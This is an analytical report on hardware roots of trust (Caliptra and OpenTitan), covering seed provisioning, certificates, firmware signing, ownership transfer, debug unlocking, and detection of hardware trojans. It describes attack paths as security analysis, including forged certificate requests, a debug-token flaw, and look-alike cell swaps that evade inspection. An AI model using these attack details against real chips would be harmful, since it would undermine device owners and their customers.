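The chip can generate its own seed, or an outside machine such as an HSM can generate it and write it into the fuses, as with Caliptra 1.0. The chip can also combine its own random number with a value from outside.

Generating seeds outside the chip is the easiest method to abuse because anyone who controls the machine that generates them can keep a list. CHIPS Alliance also warns vendors that someone could write the same seed into several chips, which would give those chips the same identity.

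If the chip generates the seed, no outside machine needs a copy, but the owner relies on the chip's random-number generator. The chipmaker supplies the generator's physical noise source, so it isn't in Caliptra's public code for reviewers to check. If the source's output were predictable, by accident or by design, someone who knew the pattern could work out the seeds without touching the chips. Combining two sources protects the seed as long as at least one is unpredictable and secret. This looks like the safest choice, but CHIPS Alliance does not require it.

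Someone who reads the seed from the fuses, or intercepts it on its way to Caliptra, also cannot compute the UDS without the obfuscation key that Caliptra uses to decrypt the seed. This key is built into the RTL and is the same in every chip of that class. Caliptra's code is public, so the chipmaker has to add its own secret value for the key before tape-out.

The protection depends on how many people know the key. Engineers who work on the final design can probably look it up. The foundry receives a layout that contains the key, so an insider there might be able to extract it. Someone who buys a chip and examines it under a microscope might also be able to. The key is therefore most useful against people who see the seeds but not the design, such as an OSAT's test staff. If the key leaks, every chip of the class loses this protection, though an attacker would still need each chip's seed.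 The chipmaker cannot change the key in chips it has already made.

The hardware secret in OpenTitan's key derivation gives similar protection, but anyone who knows the layout may be able to recover that secret too.

### Certifying a chip that does not exist

Caliptra 1.0 did not protect the certificate request on its way to the certificate authority, a weakness CHIPS Alliance acknowledges. Someone in between, such as a dishonest test operator, could replace the request with one for their own key pair. They would then have a genuine chip certificate for a program running on a laptop, without needing a real chip's seed.

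The HMAC in version 2.x is meant to prevent this. It works only if the chip and the HSM already share a key, and the provisioning guide does not specify how they get it or who else may know it. If all chips of a class use the same key, anyone who learns it can make requests that the HSM will accept.

The HMAC also doesn't stop the certificate authority from issuing false certificates. An HSM makes the signing key hard to steal, but anyone with permission to use the HSM can still have it sign a false certificate. A company that buys chips can compare the certificates with the parts it received, but a customer who rents a server never sees the chip and so cannot tell whether the certificate belongs to a real one.

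### Leaving a chip in a debug state

A chip that leaves the factory in TestUnlocked can be inspected, but in the recommended sequence it has no UDS seed or certificate yet. A chip in debug mode replaces its secrets with public test values, so it cannot sign with its certified identity.

A chip that stays in the manufacturing state (Manuf) after receiving its certificate is more useful to an attacker, because it signs with its real keys while someone with a debug connection can still interrupt Caliptra's processor. Verifiers can detect this because the certificate for the chip's first mutable code has a flag that marks a chip in this state as "not secure". Other flags mark chips that are unprovisioned or open for debugging. These flags work only if the verifier checks them and the chipmaker has connected the life-cycle signals correctly.

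### How OpenTitan divides the work

OpenTitan is more explicit about whom to distrust in the factory. According to its *Device Provisioning*, the process should not rely on the foundry or the OSAT to keep secrets. Apart from the chip itself, the only machine on the factory floor that may handle secrets is the provisioning appliance, a server with an HSM attached.

OpenTitan's *Provisioning System* describes how the appliance verifies that a chip is real. At the wafer test, the appliance issues a 256-bit Wafer Authentication Secret, which the tester passes to the chip. At the final test, after packaging, the chip signs its certificate data with a key derived from that secret, and the appliance checks the signature before it endorses the certificates. An OSAT that invented a chip would not have the secret, so it could not make a valid request.

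The weak point is the wafer test, where the equipment handles the secret. If staff there gave copies of the secret to the OSAT, the OSAT could get certificates for chips that do not exist. OpenTitan therefore assumes that the foundry and the OSAT do not collude, which is more plausible if they are independent companies than if they are divisions of the same one.

An OpenTitan chip also receives its device secrets later than a Caliptra chip receives its seed. The OpenTitan secrets go in after the chip moves to its production state, which closes the debug and test connections. Under Caliptra's guide, the seed goes in during the state before production.

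OpenTitan chips can generate their own secrets or receive them from the appliance. In the second case, the chip creates a temporary key pair, and the appliance encrypts the secrets so that only that chip can decrypt them. The tester passes along data it cannot decrypt, but the appliance has the unencrypted secrets, so its operator has to keep it secure.

A chip that fails after years of use may go back to its maker, who needs a token to unlock debug access and investigate. A stolen list of tokens could unlock many chips. OpenTitan gives each chip a different token and stores only the token's hash in the fuses. The appliance encrypts each token with a public key and does not keep the token itself. The matching private key stays in an offline HSM.

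OpenTitan publishes the appliance's software, so chipmakers can reuse it and outsiders can review it. CHIPS Alliance was still developing reference tools for Caliptra when it wrote its guide. Published tools help honest manufacturers avoid mistakes, but a buyer still cannot directly confirm which software the factory used.

### Who signs the certificate?

The chipmaker does not have to be the certificate authority. Trippel and colleagues, who work at Google and Microsoft, describe three arrangements for Caliptra:

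| Arrangement | Who has the UDS seed written? | Who certifies the IDevID key? | What the owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner makes its own chips | The owner | The owner, at the factory or later | A chip under the owner's control throughout |
| A vendor builds chips for one owner | The vendor | The owner, when the chip arrives | A chip with a UDS but no certificate |
| A vendor sells to anyone | The vendor | The vendor | A fully provisioned chip, except for field entropy |

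In the second arrangement, the vendor collects the certificate requests in the factory and sends them securely to the owner. The owner no longer needs the vendor's certificate authority, but it relies on the vendor to send requests only from real chips and to keep no copies of the seeds.

This suits a cloud provider that orders chips in large numbers, but may suit its customers less well. With either of the first two arrangements, as with Cerberus in Azure, a customer has to trust the same company for both the machine and the proof that it is genuine.

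### Replacing the maker's certificate

If a seed leaks, the chip's IDevID is permanently compromised because nobody can replace it. CHIPS Alliance therefore wants owners to depend on IDevID as little as possible after delivery. An owner who adds field entropy and registers the resulting LDevID key can check the chip's reports against that key, without needing the maker's certificate for routine use. The owner can also certify the key with its own certificate authority.

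The owner still needs the maker's certificate when first registering the LDevID key. Without the IDevID key's signature on the LDevID certificate, nothing would link the new key to the maker, and the owner might register a key from a counterfeit chip.

Anyone who steals the UDS could forge that signature, so the owner still needs a second check, such as a direct connection to the chip. CHIPS Alliance advises owners who have enrolled a chip to reject any other LDevID that the same IDevID key endorses, unless they enroll the chip again.

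Owners have to build much of this process themselves. Caliptra does not generate a certificate request for LDevID, and the CHIPS Alliance specification does not cover the owner's certificate authority. Caliptra also has no general service for revoking LDevID certificates, so an owner may need to keep its own list of accepted ones. Google or Microsoft can do this for a whole fleet, but a company with a few servers will probably keep using the maker's certificate.

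An OpenTitan owner can make a similar switch. In the process OpenTitan describes, the owner's provisioning service first checks the chip's certificates against the silicon creator's and the owner's own records. It then issues an owner certificate, and later checks start from that certificate. Here too, the owner relies on the silicon creator once before it can rely on its own certificate.

Neither method helps if the factory built a malicious chip. The chip could accept the new secret, present a valid certificate and then leak whatever it protects.

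### Can buyers share the checking?

Google and Microsoft have told NIST that cloud providers cannot solve this problem alone. At a NIST workshop on tracing chips through the supply chain on January 27, 2026, *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026) presented the views of cloud and computer companies. Jeff Andersen of Google and Eric Eilertson of Microsoft spoke about "Trustworthy Ingestion of Secure Silicon", or how a provider accepts new chips into its data centers. According to NIST's summary, they said that customers rely on the provider's hardware to keep their data confidential and intact, so the provider has to verify that the hardware is authentic. The summary does not include a proposal for how companies should do this together.

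*Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) reports that workshop participants agreed on the problem, but few wanted to give up their internal systems for a universal one. Companies were willing to agree on standards and terminology but reluctant to reveal proprietary data, and they did not settle who should pay. Cloud providers and chip companies aimed to agree within six months on the minimum information to record about each chip. In May 2026, NIST planned to start work on a prototype in the next couple of months and expected to hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027.

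A transparency log would be one form of shared checking. Anyone can add entries to this public list under agreed rules, but nobody can quietly remove them. Web certificate authorities already record certificates in such logs, which helps website owners notice certificates issued to impostors. A log of chip certificates could expose two chips with the same key, or a vendor that issued more certificates than it sold chips. It would not expose a copied UDS, because the thief would use the real chip's certificate.

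Neither Caliptra nor OpenTitan appears to use a public log of this kind or a certificate authority shared by competing chipmakers. OpenTitan specifies a device registry where owners can get certificates and lists of revoked ones, but the silicon creator supplies both, so the registry is not an independent check on the creator.

In the closest working example, Microsoft collects the identities of root-of-trust chips, including Cerberus chips and TPMs, during manufacturing so that it can keep unknown devices out of Azure. It protects these records with its confidential ledger, a tamper-evident database that runs in hardware-protected memory. The ledger makes it harder for someone to add a rogue device to the records unnoticed, but Microsoft still decides which devices belong in them.

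## Who controls the firmware after the chip is sold?

Anyone can download, modify and compile Caliptra's firmware, but a production chip runs only firmware with valid signatures, and it checks the signing keys against hashes in its fuses. Changing even one instruction invalidates the existing signatures. Only the holders of the private keys can make new ones, so they decide which versions the chip can run.

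### Caliptra's two signatures

Caliptra's ROM requires firmware signatures from both the chip's vendor and its owner. A hash of the vendor's keys goes into the chip's fuses during manufacture. According to CHIPS Alliance, this hash covers a list of up to four elliptic-curve keys, plus up to four ML-DSA keys or 32 LMS keys. If a thief steals one of these keys, the vendor can sign its next release with another, and a fuse bit can then permanently block the stolen key. Switching keys requires a cold boot because Caliptra does not accept a different key during an update without a restart.

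Storing the owner's key hash in the fuses is optional. If the hash is set, the ROM rejects any package without that owner's signature. If it is blank, the ROM uses whatever owner key comes with the package, so anyone can sign as the owner. Caliptra includes the key's hash in its attestation either way, so a verifier can detect the wrong owner, but only after the firmware has started.

The vendor can run any firmware on a chip with no owner hash by generating an owner key itself, but it needs the owner's agreement if the chip has an owner hash. The owner can never run its own build, but it can refuse to sign a release that it distrusts or has not tested. This veto also helps if someone steals the vendor's key, because malicious firmware signed with that key would still lack the owner's signature.

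A very large customer can get around the limit by ordering its own chip design and having its own keys put in the fuses that would normally hold the vendor's.

### Blocking old versions

The vendor gives each release a security version number so that the chip can block old releases whose signatures are still valid. The ROM rejects any release whose number is below a counter in the fuses, and this counter can only increase.

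Suppose version 7 fixes a serious bug, and the owner signs and installs it. While the counter stays at 6, the owner can go back to version 6 if version 7 is unstable. Once somebody raises the counter to 7, version 6 will never start on that chip again. The chip's certificate lists both the firmware version and the counter, so a verifier can tell whether the chip would still accept the old version. CHIPS Alliance requires room for at least 64 increases and expects companies to use them sparingly.

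The vendor chooses the version numbers, but the chipmaker decides who can raise the counter or block a key. The Caliptra specification requires access to these fuses to be controlled but does not define the mechanism. Someone with unrestricted access could raise the counter above the version number of every existing release, or block all the vendor's keys, and the chip would never load Caliptra's firmware again. Another fuse turns off the version check for servers in which a separate root of trust performs it.

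### OpenTitan's owner signs its own code

In OpenTitan, the silicon creator signs ROM_EXT, the first updatable stage, and the owner signs what runs after it. The owner can therefore update its own firmware without anyone else's approval.

Google wrote in March 2026 that OpenTitan's ownership transfer "helps to move away from co-signing" and gives owners full control of their update schedule. It did not explain co-signing, but the term normally means that two parties sign the same firmware, so an update has to wait for the slower one. Caliptra works this way on chips with an owner hash. An OpenTitan owner has to wait for another party only for fixes to ROM_EXT, which is probably what Google meant.

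One company can be both the silicon creator and the silicon owner. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* assigns the production keys that check ROM_EXT to the "SKU owner", the company that controls a particular model of the chip. The SKU owner may represent either the creator or the owner. The silicon owner may be someone other than the person who bought the computer. In a Chromebook, it is probably Google.

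### Changing the owner

An OpenTitan chip stores its owner's public keys in a configuration that the owner signs. In a draft protocol, OpenTitan describes how to replace this configuration "without assistance (or interference) from the manufacturer":

1. The current owner signs an unlock command. The command either lets anyone take over the chip or names one new owner by public key.
2. The new owner receives the chip and writes a configuration with its own keys.
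3. The new owner puts its firmware in the spare half of the flash memory. The chip tries to start it and returns to the old firmware if it is not valid.
4. The new owner signs an activation command, and the chip locks itself to the new keys.

Under OpenTitan's earlier specification, either the previous owner or the silicon creator must endorse the new owner's keys. The creator can endorse a buyer for an unlocked chip but cannot unlock a chip that still has an owner. The later draft makes endorsement optional, so an owner can unlock a chip for anyone without knowing who will buy it, but a thief could then claim the chip in transit.

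ROM_EXT enforces the ownership rules, but the silicon creator signs ROM_EXT and could in principle sign a version that ignores them. A careful owner could detect the change, because a different ROM_EXT gives the chip different attestation keys.

A thief with a stolen unlock key could transfer ownership of the chip, so an owner can limit that key to changes that keep the same owner. Some models may not allow transfers at all. In these models, the owner's keys are in ROM_EXT, where only the silicon creator can change them.

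A new owner can also reset the minimum version number for its own firmware. Without this, a chip whose previous owner had reached version 9 would reject the new owner's version 1.

### Buying second-hand servers

A cloud company that buys used servers with Caliptra in their processors may be unable to install firmware updates without the first owner's approval. If the first owner burned its key hash directly into the fuses, every update needs that owner's signature for the rest of the chip's life, unless the manufacturer can rework the chip at considerable expense.

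Device Ownership Transfer is meant to avoid this. Hillier and Zhang of NVIDIA wrote the OCP specification, and the Caliptra project is adding the feature to subsystem mode. An owner has two key pairs. The code key checks firmware, and the lock key controls who may replace the code key. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* explains how the chip can keep both public keys in ordinary flash memory, in a record that nobody can forge. Slightly simplified, the chip computes

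```
record key = KDF(chip's secret, number of burned fuses)
tag        = HMAC(record key, owner's public keys)
```

and accepts the record only if the tag is correct. Locking the chip to an owner burns one fuse and unlocking it burns another, so an odd number means that the chip is locked. Each change also produces a new record key, so a previous owner cannot regain control by copying its old record back into the flash. The number of changes is limited. CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide* recommends at least 64 fuses, enough for 32 owners in turn, and the reference design has 256.

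If the seller unlocked the processors before shipping them, the seller's code key disappears when the power goes off. The buyer then installs its own keys, locks the chips and signs its own approvals from then on. CHIPS Alliance stresses in a blog post about reselling servers that the old and new owners should not need to deal with each other. However, whoever installs a key first becomes the owner, so a thief could lock the servers in transit. Hillier and Zhang accept this risk and rely on attestation to reveal the wrong owner and on the vendor to remove that owner.

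If the seller went out of business without unlocking the chips, the buyer needs the vendor's help. The vendor can sign a challenge from the chip with a special key, which resets ownership to its factory state, according to CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol*. The process is meant for repairs, but it also lets the vendor remove an owner's veto. Vendors may let owners disable the process when they lock a chip. If the seller did that and then lost its lock key, the buyer may be unable to unlock the chip.

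Chipmakers can enable another way to release many servers at once. CHIPS Alliance's *MCU Firmware Format* describes signed firmware containing ownership commands, which the control unit's ROM carries out before starting the firmware. A seller could unlock all its servers with an ordinary update. But someone who steals the code-signing key can also unlock a chip without the lock key, so keeping the two keys apart gives less protection.

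A smooth transfer frees the buyer from the first owner, but the vendor must still sign every release of Caliptra's firmware. If the vendor ends support, the buyer can find a bug in the public source and write a fix, but its chips will reject the fix without the vendor's signature.

### Who can open a chip for debugging?

Someone who can stop a chip's processor and change its memory doesn't need a signature to run their own code, so debug access is another form of control. In subsystem mode, Caliptra has up to eight debug levels for chips in production use. The fuses hold a separate key hash for each level, as CHIPS Alliance's *rom fuses* shows. Unlocking a chip takes four steps:

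1. An engineer connects to the chip and requests a level.
2. The chip returns its identifier and a new random challenge.
3. A signing service, normally the chipmaker's, signs the identifier, the challenge and the level with an elliptic-curve key and an ML-DSA key. The result is an unlock token.
4. The ROM compares the public keys with the hash for that level, checks both signatures and opens the level.

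This process does not require the owner's approval, although a chipmaker could give an owner the key for one of the levels. Hillier and Zhang mention that ownership transfer could be extended to include debug authorization. For now, the owner's main protection is controlling who can physically reach the server.

A verifier should reject any report with the debug flag in its certificate. CHIPS Alliance also requires Caliptra to enter its debug state whenever the surrounding SoC does. Otherwise an engineer could read a customer's data from the main processor while Caliptra reported that everything was normal.

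The flag describes only the current session. The chip returns to its normal state at the next cold boot, and later reports do not show that anyone had opened it.

### A token for the wrong chip

OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a fault in the last of those steps. Caliptra checked the unlock token's signatures but not whether the token was for the chip that received it.

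Suppose an engineer has permission to unlock chip A, a laboratory sample, but wants to unlock chip B in a production server. The engineer requests a challenge from B and sends it to the signing service with A's identifier. The service signs the request because the engineer has permission to unlock A. B accepts the token because it contains B's challenge and the signatures are valid.

The fault was useful only to someone with access to the signing service. An old token would not work, because the chip generates a new challenge each time. The attacker also could not unlock chips with different unlock keys. OSV therefore gives the fault a severity of 1.8 out of 10. A cloud provider might consider it more serious if the provider relies on the identifier to keep permission to debug a sample from also covering a customer's server. However, the fault affected only the decision to unlock, so B should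 still have erased its secrets and set the debug flag, which a verifier could have noticed.

The affected versions include Caliptra ROM 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 and 2.1.0 to 2.1.1. Vendors can update the firmware, which had the same fault, but cannot change the ROM in finished chips. For those chips, whoever runs the signing service has to assume that a token issued for one chip may unlock any other chip with the same unlock key.

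### Which powers move to the owner?

Caliptra mainly gives the owner a veto over firmware, while OpenTitan also lets the owner write most of the code that runs on the chip. In both designs, the manufacturer normally keeps control of the first updatable code and of debug access.

| Power | Caliptra | OpenTitan |
|---|---|---|
| Issue new firmware | The vendor | The silicon creator for ROM_EXT, and the owner for later stages |
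| Refuse a release | The owner, if the chip is locked to its key | The owner, for its own code |
| Release the chip to a new owner | The owner, or the vendor through its override | The owner, if the model allows transfers |
| Authorize debugging | The holder of the unlock key, normally the chipmaker | The silicon creator |

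## Can anyone check that a finished chip matches the published design?

Firmware signatures and attestation keys protect a chip only if its circuit matches the public source code. No outsider can confirm that for a current data-center processor. On chips made with older manufacturing processes, researchers can find many kinds of change with a microscope or an infrared camera, but some changes can't be detected with either.

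### From source code to silicon

A design goes through five steps between RTL and a finished chip:

1. **Synthesis.** A program translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from the factory's standard-cell library, a catalog of small ready-made circuits.
2. **Placement and routing.** Another program gives each cell a position and draws the wires. The result is the layout, usually a GDSII file, which contains the shapes in every layer of the chip.
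3. **Masks.** The factory or a supplier turns the layout into masks, the stencils for printing each layer.
4. **Fabrication.** The factory builds the transistors and wires on a silicon wafer.
5. **Packaging and delivery.** Often another company cuts up the wafer, packages the chips and ships them.

The published code is only the input to the first step in making a chip. Chipmakers normally use commercial design software, and they have to keep the factory's library confidential.

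The chipmaker also has to change the circuit. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Integration Specification* tells integrators to replace generic buffers, flip-flops and other basic parts with cells from the factory's library. Caliptra contains redundant logic to resist fault attacks, which design software normally deletes to save space. Integrators must therefore mark these cells as protected, then check that the netlist still matches the RTL. An outsider cannot repeat this check without the netlist.

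Even with the same tools, an outsider could not reproduce the exact netlist, because it contains secrets. A Caliptra integrator adds the obfuscation key just before tape-out. OpenTitan's design tools fill in random constants, and Schaffner's *Add support for generating random netlist constants* made these repeatable for anyone who has the starting seed. If a chipmaker keeps its seed private, its circuit differs slightly from any public build.

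A malicious change to a circuit is called a hardware trojan. Someone could introduce one at any step:

| Step | What outsiders cannot inspect | Possible hidden change |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | The chipmaker's netlist and the commercial software | An employee or a compromised tool adds or removes gates. |
| Placement and routing | The layout and suppliers' ready-made blocks | A supplier hides a function in its block. |
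| Masks | The file transfer and the masks | Someone swaps one cell for another that looks the same. |
| Fabrication | The factory's process settings | The factory alters the electrical properties of a few transistors. |
| Packaging and delivery | The silicon under the package | Someone substitutes a different chip. |

Substituting a chip takes the least skill. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) describes opening microSD cards with the same brand and product name while tracing a batch of faulty products. The chips inside varied widely, and he suspected that some came from unauthorized production runs.

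### What the public repositories leave out

Caliptra leaves out most of the physical work. Each integrator supplies the memories, fuses and noise source. CHIPS Alliance also excludes from Caliptra the integration of the factory's own components, physical countermeasures, analog circuits, testing and initialization after manufacture, and certification. Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that require opening the chip.

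OpenTitan covers a whole chip, but much of the chip's resistance to physical attack comes from a closed block. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* describes how this block connects to the rest of the chip. The block contains the clocks, voltage regulators, source of random bits and tamper sensors. Nuvoton, which makes the chip, controls whether most of the block's countermeasures are on.

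The public random-number generator cannot work without such a source. OpenTitan's *CSRNG HWIP Technical Specification* requires one that meets both US and German standards for physical randomness. As with Caliptra, outsiders cannot inspect the source itself.

The repository contains a simulated stand-in for the fuse memory. According to a code comment reproduced in *Entity*, an automatically generated documentation page from TerosTechnology, the simulation may need adjusting once developers have written a "closed source wrapper" for the real memory. Flash memory is also the factory's own design. Neither project publishes the final layout of a production chip, which an inspector would need as a reference.

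### How small can a trojan be?

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) produced complete layouts of Ibex, the processor core in OpenTitan, then swapped a few cells in the circuit that decides whether a program may perform a privileged operation. Swapping two cells was enough to give every program on the processor full privileges.

In the 28-nanometer version, the team made two swaps between inverters, which output the opposite of their input, and buffers, which pass their input through unchanged. In the 65-nanometer version, the team made three swaps between another pair of logical opposites. The swaps made the privilege check always succeed in both versions, so any program could read protected keys or bypass secure boot checks. Each new cell had its connections in the same places as the one it replaced, so the team did not have to move any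 wires. The team did not have the altered chips manufactured.

A single person with access to the layout file could make such a change, either at the factory or by intercepting the file on its way there. The factory would then produce the altered chip using its normal procedures.

This trojan is always active, so a test program that attempts a forbidden operation would expose it. A trojan activated by a secret trigger would escape most tests, but it needs many more cells. OpenTitan also runs two copies of Ibex and compares them, so an attacker would probably have to alter both copies or disable the comparison. That is harder, but it might still take only a few cells.

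A factory can alter a chip without changing any shapes, by adjusting its doping, the small amounts of other elements added to silicon to control how it conducts. Huang cites 2013 research that proposed trojans made only by changing the doping of some transistors, and says most inspection methods, including ordinary electron microscopy, would miss them. Dorschel and colleagues note that specialized electron microscopy can make doping visible, but expect it to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip.

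### Comparing a chip with its layout

The most thorough public test of chip inspection is a 2023 case study, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. It examined four chips from successively finer manufacturing processes. A red team created ten small differences between each chip and its layout as stand-ins for trojans. In four places the chip had a logic cell where the layout had only filler, and in six it had a different logic cell from the one in the layout. Together the 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells.

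A blue team then had to find them. It milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the transistor layer, then photographed that layer with a scanning electron microscope. Software aligned the images with the layout, cut out each cell and compared it with a reference image of the same cell type.

| Process | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
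|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software took at most five hours per chip, and a person could check a few hundred false alarms by hand. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. The results "spark optimism for the Trojan seekers," according to the abstract posted by IACR (2022), an association of cryptography researchers.

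Puschner and colleagues suggested that better images or better software might reveal the three cells they had missed. Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images and found that this was only partly true. For each type of cell, they combined 50 examples to remove the noise and recorded the positions of the vias, the small vertical connections that show up as bright dots. They found all 40 changes this way.

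But the red team had chosen its replacements at random. In the 28-nanometer library, five pairs of cells with different functions have identical via patterns, and the 90- and 40-nanometer libraries each have one such pair. The 65-nanometer library has no identical pairs, though some are nearly identical. An attacker who picks from these pairs, as in the Ibex backdoor, could defeat the improved method too, and sharper images of the same layer would not help much.

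Designers can prevent this by not using the look-alike cells. For the 28-nanometer Ibex, excluding nine types of cell increased the area by only 0.013% and the power by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. The chipmaker has to exclude the cells before tape-out, so a buyer cannot add the protection later.

Because this kind of inspection destroys the chip, the result applies to the other chips only if they are the same.

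### Looking through the back of a chip

Huang developed an infrared method for inspecting the actual chip a person will use. Silicon blocks visible light but is transparent at wavelengths slightly above 1,000 nanometers, which an ordinary digital camera can detect once its infrared filter is removed. In many modern packages the back of the silicon faces outward, so a user can shine infrared light into it and photograph the lowest metal layer while the chip is on its circuit board.

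The wavelength limits the detail to about one micron. A logic gate in a 28-nanometer process is roughly 0.8 microns tall, so it appears as a blur. Huang has since automated the method, and bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* reports scans that take seconds per square millimeter. He expects to be able to count the gates on a 130-nanometer chip. At 22 nanometers, he can only rule out additions of more than a couple dozen flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit.

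Huang used infrared imaging to check the Baochip-1x, his mostly open 22-nanometer security chip. Its designers could have hidden several kilobytes of memory that appears only after a program sends a secret sequence, without noticeably changing the chip's size or power use. The memory blocks in the images matched the published RTL. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) concludes that an attacker who can customize the factory's memory might still hide a few dozen bytes. That is enough for a copy of a cryptographic key, though the attacker would also have to hide the logic that uses it.

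Infrared images show little of the wiring and cannot reveal a swap between two similar cells. Huang therefore combines them with scan chains, test circuits that link a chip's registers so that a tester can load a pattern, run the logic and read the result. A trojan could detect the test and return the correct answers, but it would need extra gates, and the infrared images limit how many could go unnoticed.

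This combination conflicts with protecting the keys in a root of trust. A scan chain can expose everything in a chip's registers, so manufacturers usually disable it after the factory test and keep the test patterns secret. bunniestudios suggests letting users run the test once and then disable the scan chain permanently. The chip would then have to reach its owner without any secrets installed, and few owners are equipped to install them.

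### Would this work on a current accelerator?

Neither imaging method could verify a current AI accelerator. These chips use processes of about 5 nanometers or less, while the smallest processes tested in the studies above were 28 nanometers for electron microscopy and 22 for infrared. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as processes shrink, though they base this on only four libraries.

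Size is another obstacle. Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimeter at 28 nanometers. At that rate, photographing an 800-square-millimeter accelerator with one microscope would take more than three years, and its smaller features would require more detailed images. The inspector would also need the layout, which the chipmaker and the factory keep confidential.

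Infrared inspection is fast enough, but each pixel would cover many gates. The owner would also have to remove the cooling hardware to see the chip.

X-ray ptychography builds a three-dimensional image from scattered X-rays. It can show individual transistors without destroying the chip, but it needs a particle accelerator the size of a building. bunniestudios gives its speed as about three hours for 20 cubic microns. At that rate, scanning a layer one micron thick across Caliptra's quarter of a square millimeter would take over four years.

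A standalone chip like OpenTitan's Earl Grey is a more realistic candidate for checking, because a security chip does not need the newest manufacturing process. Huang considers a 22 or 28 nanometer process fast enough for a chip that stores and uses root keys.

### Do a small block and several samples help?

A defender of open designs could reply that buyers need to inspect only the root of trust, not the whole accelerator. The root of trust is tiny, its source is public, and buyers could examine samples from several factories, so anyone who tampered with it would run a serious risk of being caught.

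Because Caliptra is a small block, photographing it at the speed of the 2023 study would take about nine hours instead of three years. Inspectors could also use the public RTL to identify what each region should contain. But a trojan would work just as well outside Caliptra, in the wire that delivers a measurement, the noise source or the logic that enforces Caliptra's decisions. These parts belong to the surrounding chip, so inspecting only Caliptra would not reveal the change.

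Sampling works well against a change that affects many chips. If a fraction f of a shipment contains a trojan that the inspection can detect, then the chance of catching it with n random samples is

chance = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If half the chips are bad, a sample of seven has a 99% chance of including at least one bad chip, but if only one in a hundred is bad, the buyer has to destroy 459 chips for the same chance. A trojan in the masks normally appears in every chip printed with them, so one sample is enough. The buyer should choose the samples from the delivered stock, since a dishonest supplier would pick clean ones.

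Inspecting a sample of chips gives almost no protection against an attacker who targets one customer or one server, because the attacker can swap a few chips after the inspection. Huang calls this gap between the time of check and the time of use the common weakness of existing methods, and he tries to close it with infrared inspection.

Using several factories offers limited protection. Each factory has its own cell library, so chips from two factories have different layouts and an inspector cannot compare their images directly. Each server still depends on the factory that made its chip, unless the owner installs roots of trust from two factories and requires both to approve the firmware. An attacker would then have to compromise both factories or put a trojan in a netlist that both chips share. In practice, OpenTitan's standalone chip has only one producer, and moving a large processor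 to a second factory means redoing much of the physical design.

These measures can still deter an attacker who wants to stay hidden. A factory that alters every chip risks its whole business if even one buyer inspects a chip closely. The deterrent is much weaker against a government that wants access to a few machines.

### Checks during manufacture, and open layouts

Another approach is to collect evidence during manufacturing. At the NIST workshop where Andersen and colleagues presented in January 2026, Effendi Leobandung of IBM described a way to detect tampering from data recorded on the production line, without destroying any chips. This could cover every wafer, but because the factory produces the data, the method seems better suited to catching a dishonest employee than a dishonest factory.

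Bellemare sets a more demanding goal called proof of fabrication, which would let anyone verify that a physical chip matches its open design, even if the manufacturer is an adversary. He lists it as an open research challenge.

Public manufacturing data would make that easier. Outsiders can already regenerate a layout from the source with an open 130-nanometer process, as *Basilisk* showed. To compare a layout with real silicon, Huang imaged a chip made in SKY130, another open 130-nanometer process, and overlaid the positions of the individual cells from its design files. Anyone with a similar camera and a copy of the chip can repeat the comparison.

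Open layouts also let researchers practice attacking and defending realistic designs. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2024) describes a competition in which some teams inserted trojans into finished layouts and others tried to make the layouts resistant. The organizers banned the easiest tactic, which was to use the filler and spare cells that take up unused space. They released the layouts, trojans, defenses and design setup.

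bunnie studios estimates that it could take more than a decade before open manufacturing tools and data can support economically competitive chips. Huang is betting that processes around 22 nanometers will become more open within that time, as factories compete for customers on older equipment. That would suit a separate security chip, but a root of trust inside a processor has to use the same process as the processor.

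## What can go wrong when a company builds the block into its own chip?

The root of trust can fail because the integrator connected it wrongly, even if the factory builds the chip exactly as designed. CHIPS Alliance gives integrators about 70 requirements and recommendations for supplying and connecting the parts that Caliptra's code leaves out, along with the evidence it expects for each. For most, this evidence is a "statement of conformance", in which the integrator declares that it has complied. CHIPS Alliance asks for a test on the finished chip for only five, all about fuses.

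### What the chipmaker has to supply

The UDS seed must go straight from the fuses to Caliptra, with no debugging path that could substitute another value. If such a path exists, an attacker who has copied one chip's seed could load it into a second chip of the same class, giving both the same identity. A chipmaker can reduce this risk with a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives a value from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. If a PUF supplies the obfuscation key that decrypts the seed, one chip's seed is useless in another, and the key does not appear in the design files.

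The chipmaker also has to keep the obfuscation key out of the scan chain used for testing. Before a scan starts, the chip must signal Caliptra for 5,000 clock cycles so that Caliptra can erase its secrets. If the chipmaker gets this wrong, someone with test equipment may be able to read the keys.

In passive mode, the chipmaker can feed Caliptra random numbers from elsewhere on the chip. Caliptra accepts these numbers from any component unless the chipmaker restricts which components may write them. Without that restriction, an attacker who controls one component could choose the numbers and weaken the fault-attack defenses that depend on them.

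A chipmaker that uses Caliptra's own generator must adjust the generator's health tests to suit its noise source. One of these tests rejects samples if the same bit repeats too many times in a row. CHIPS Alliance recommends setting the limit to

limit = 40 / H + 1

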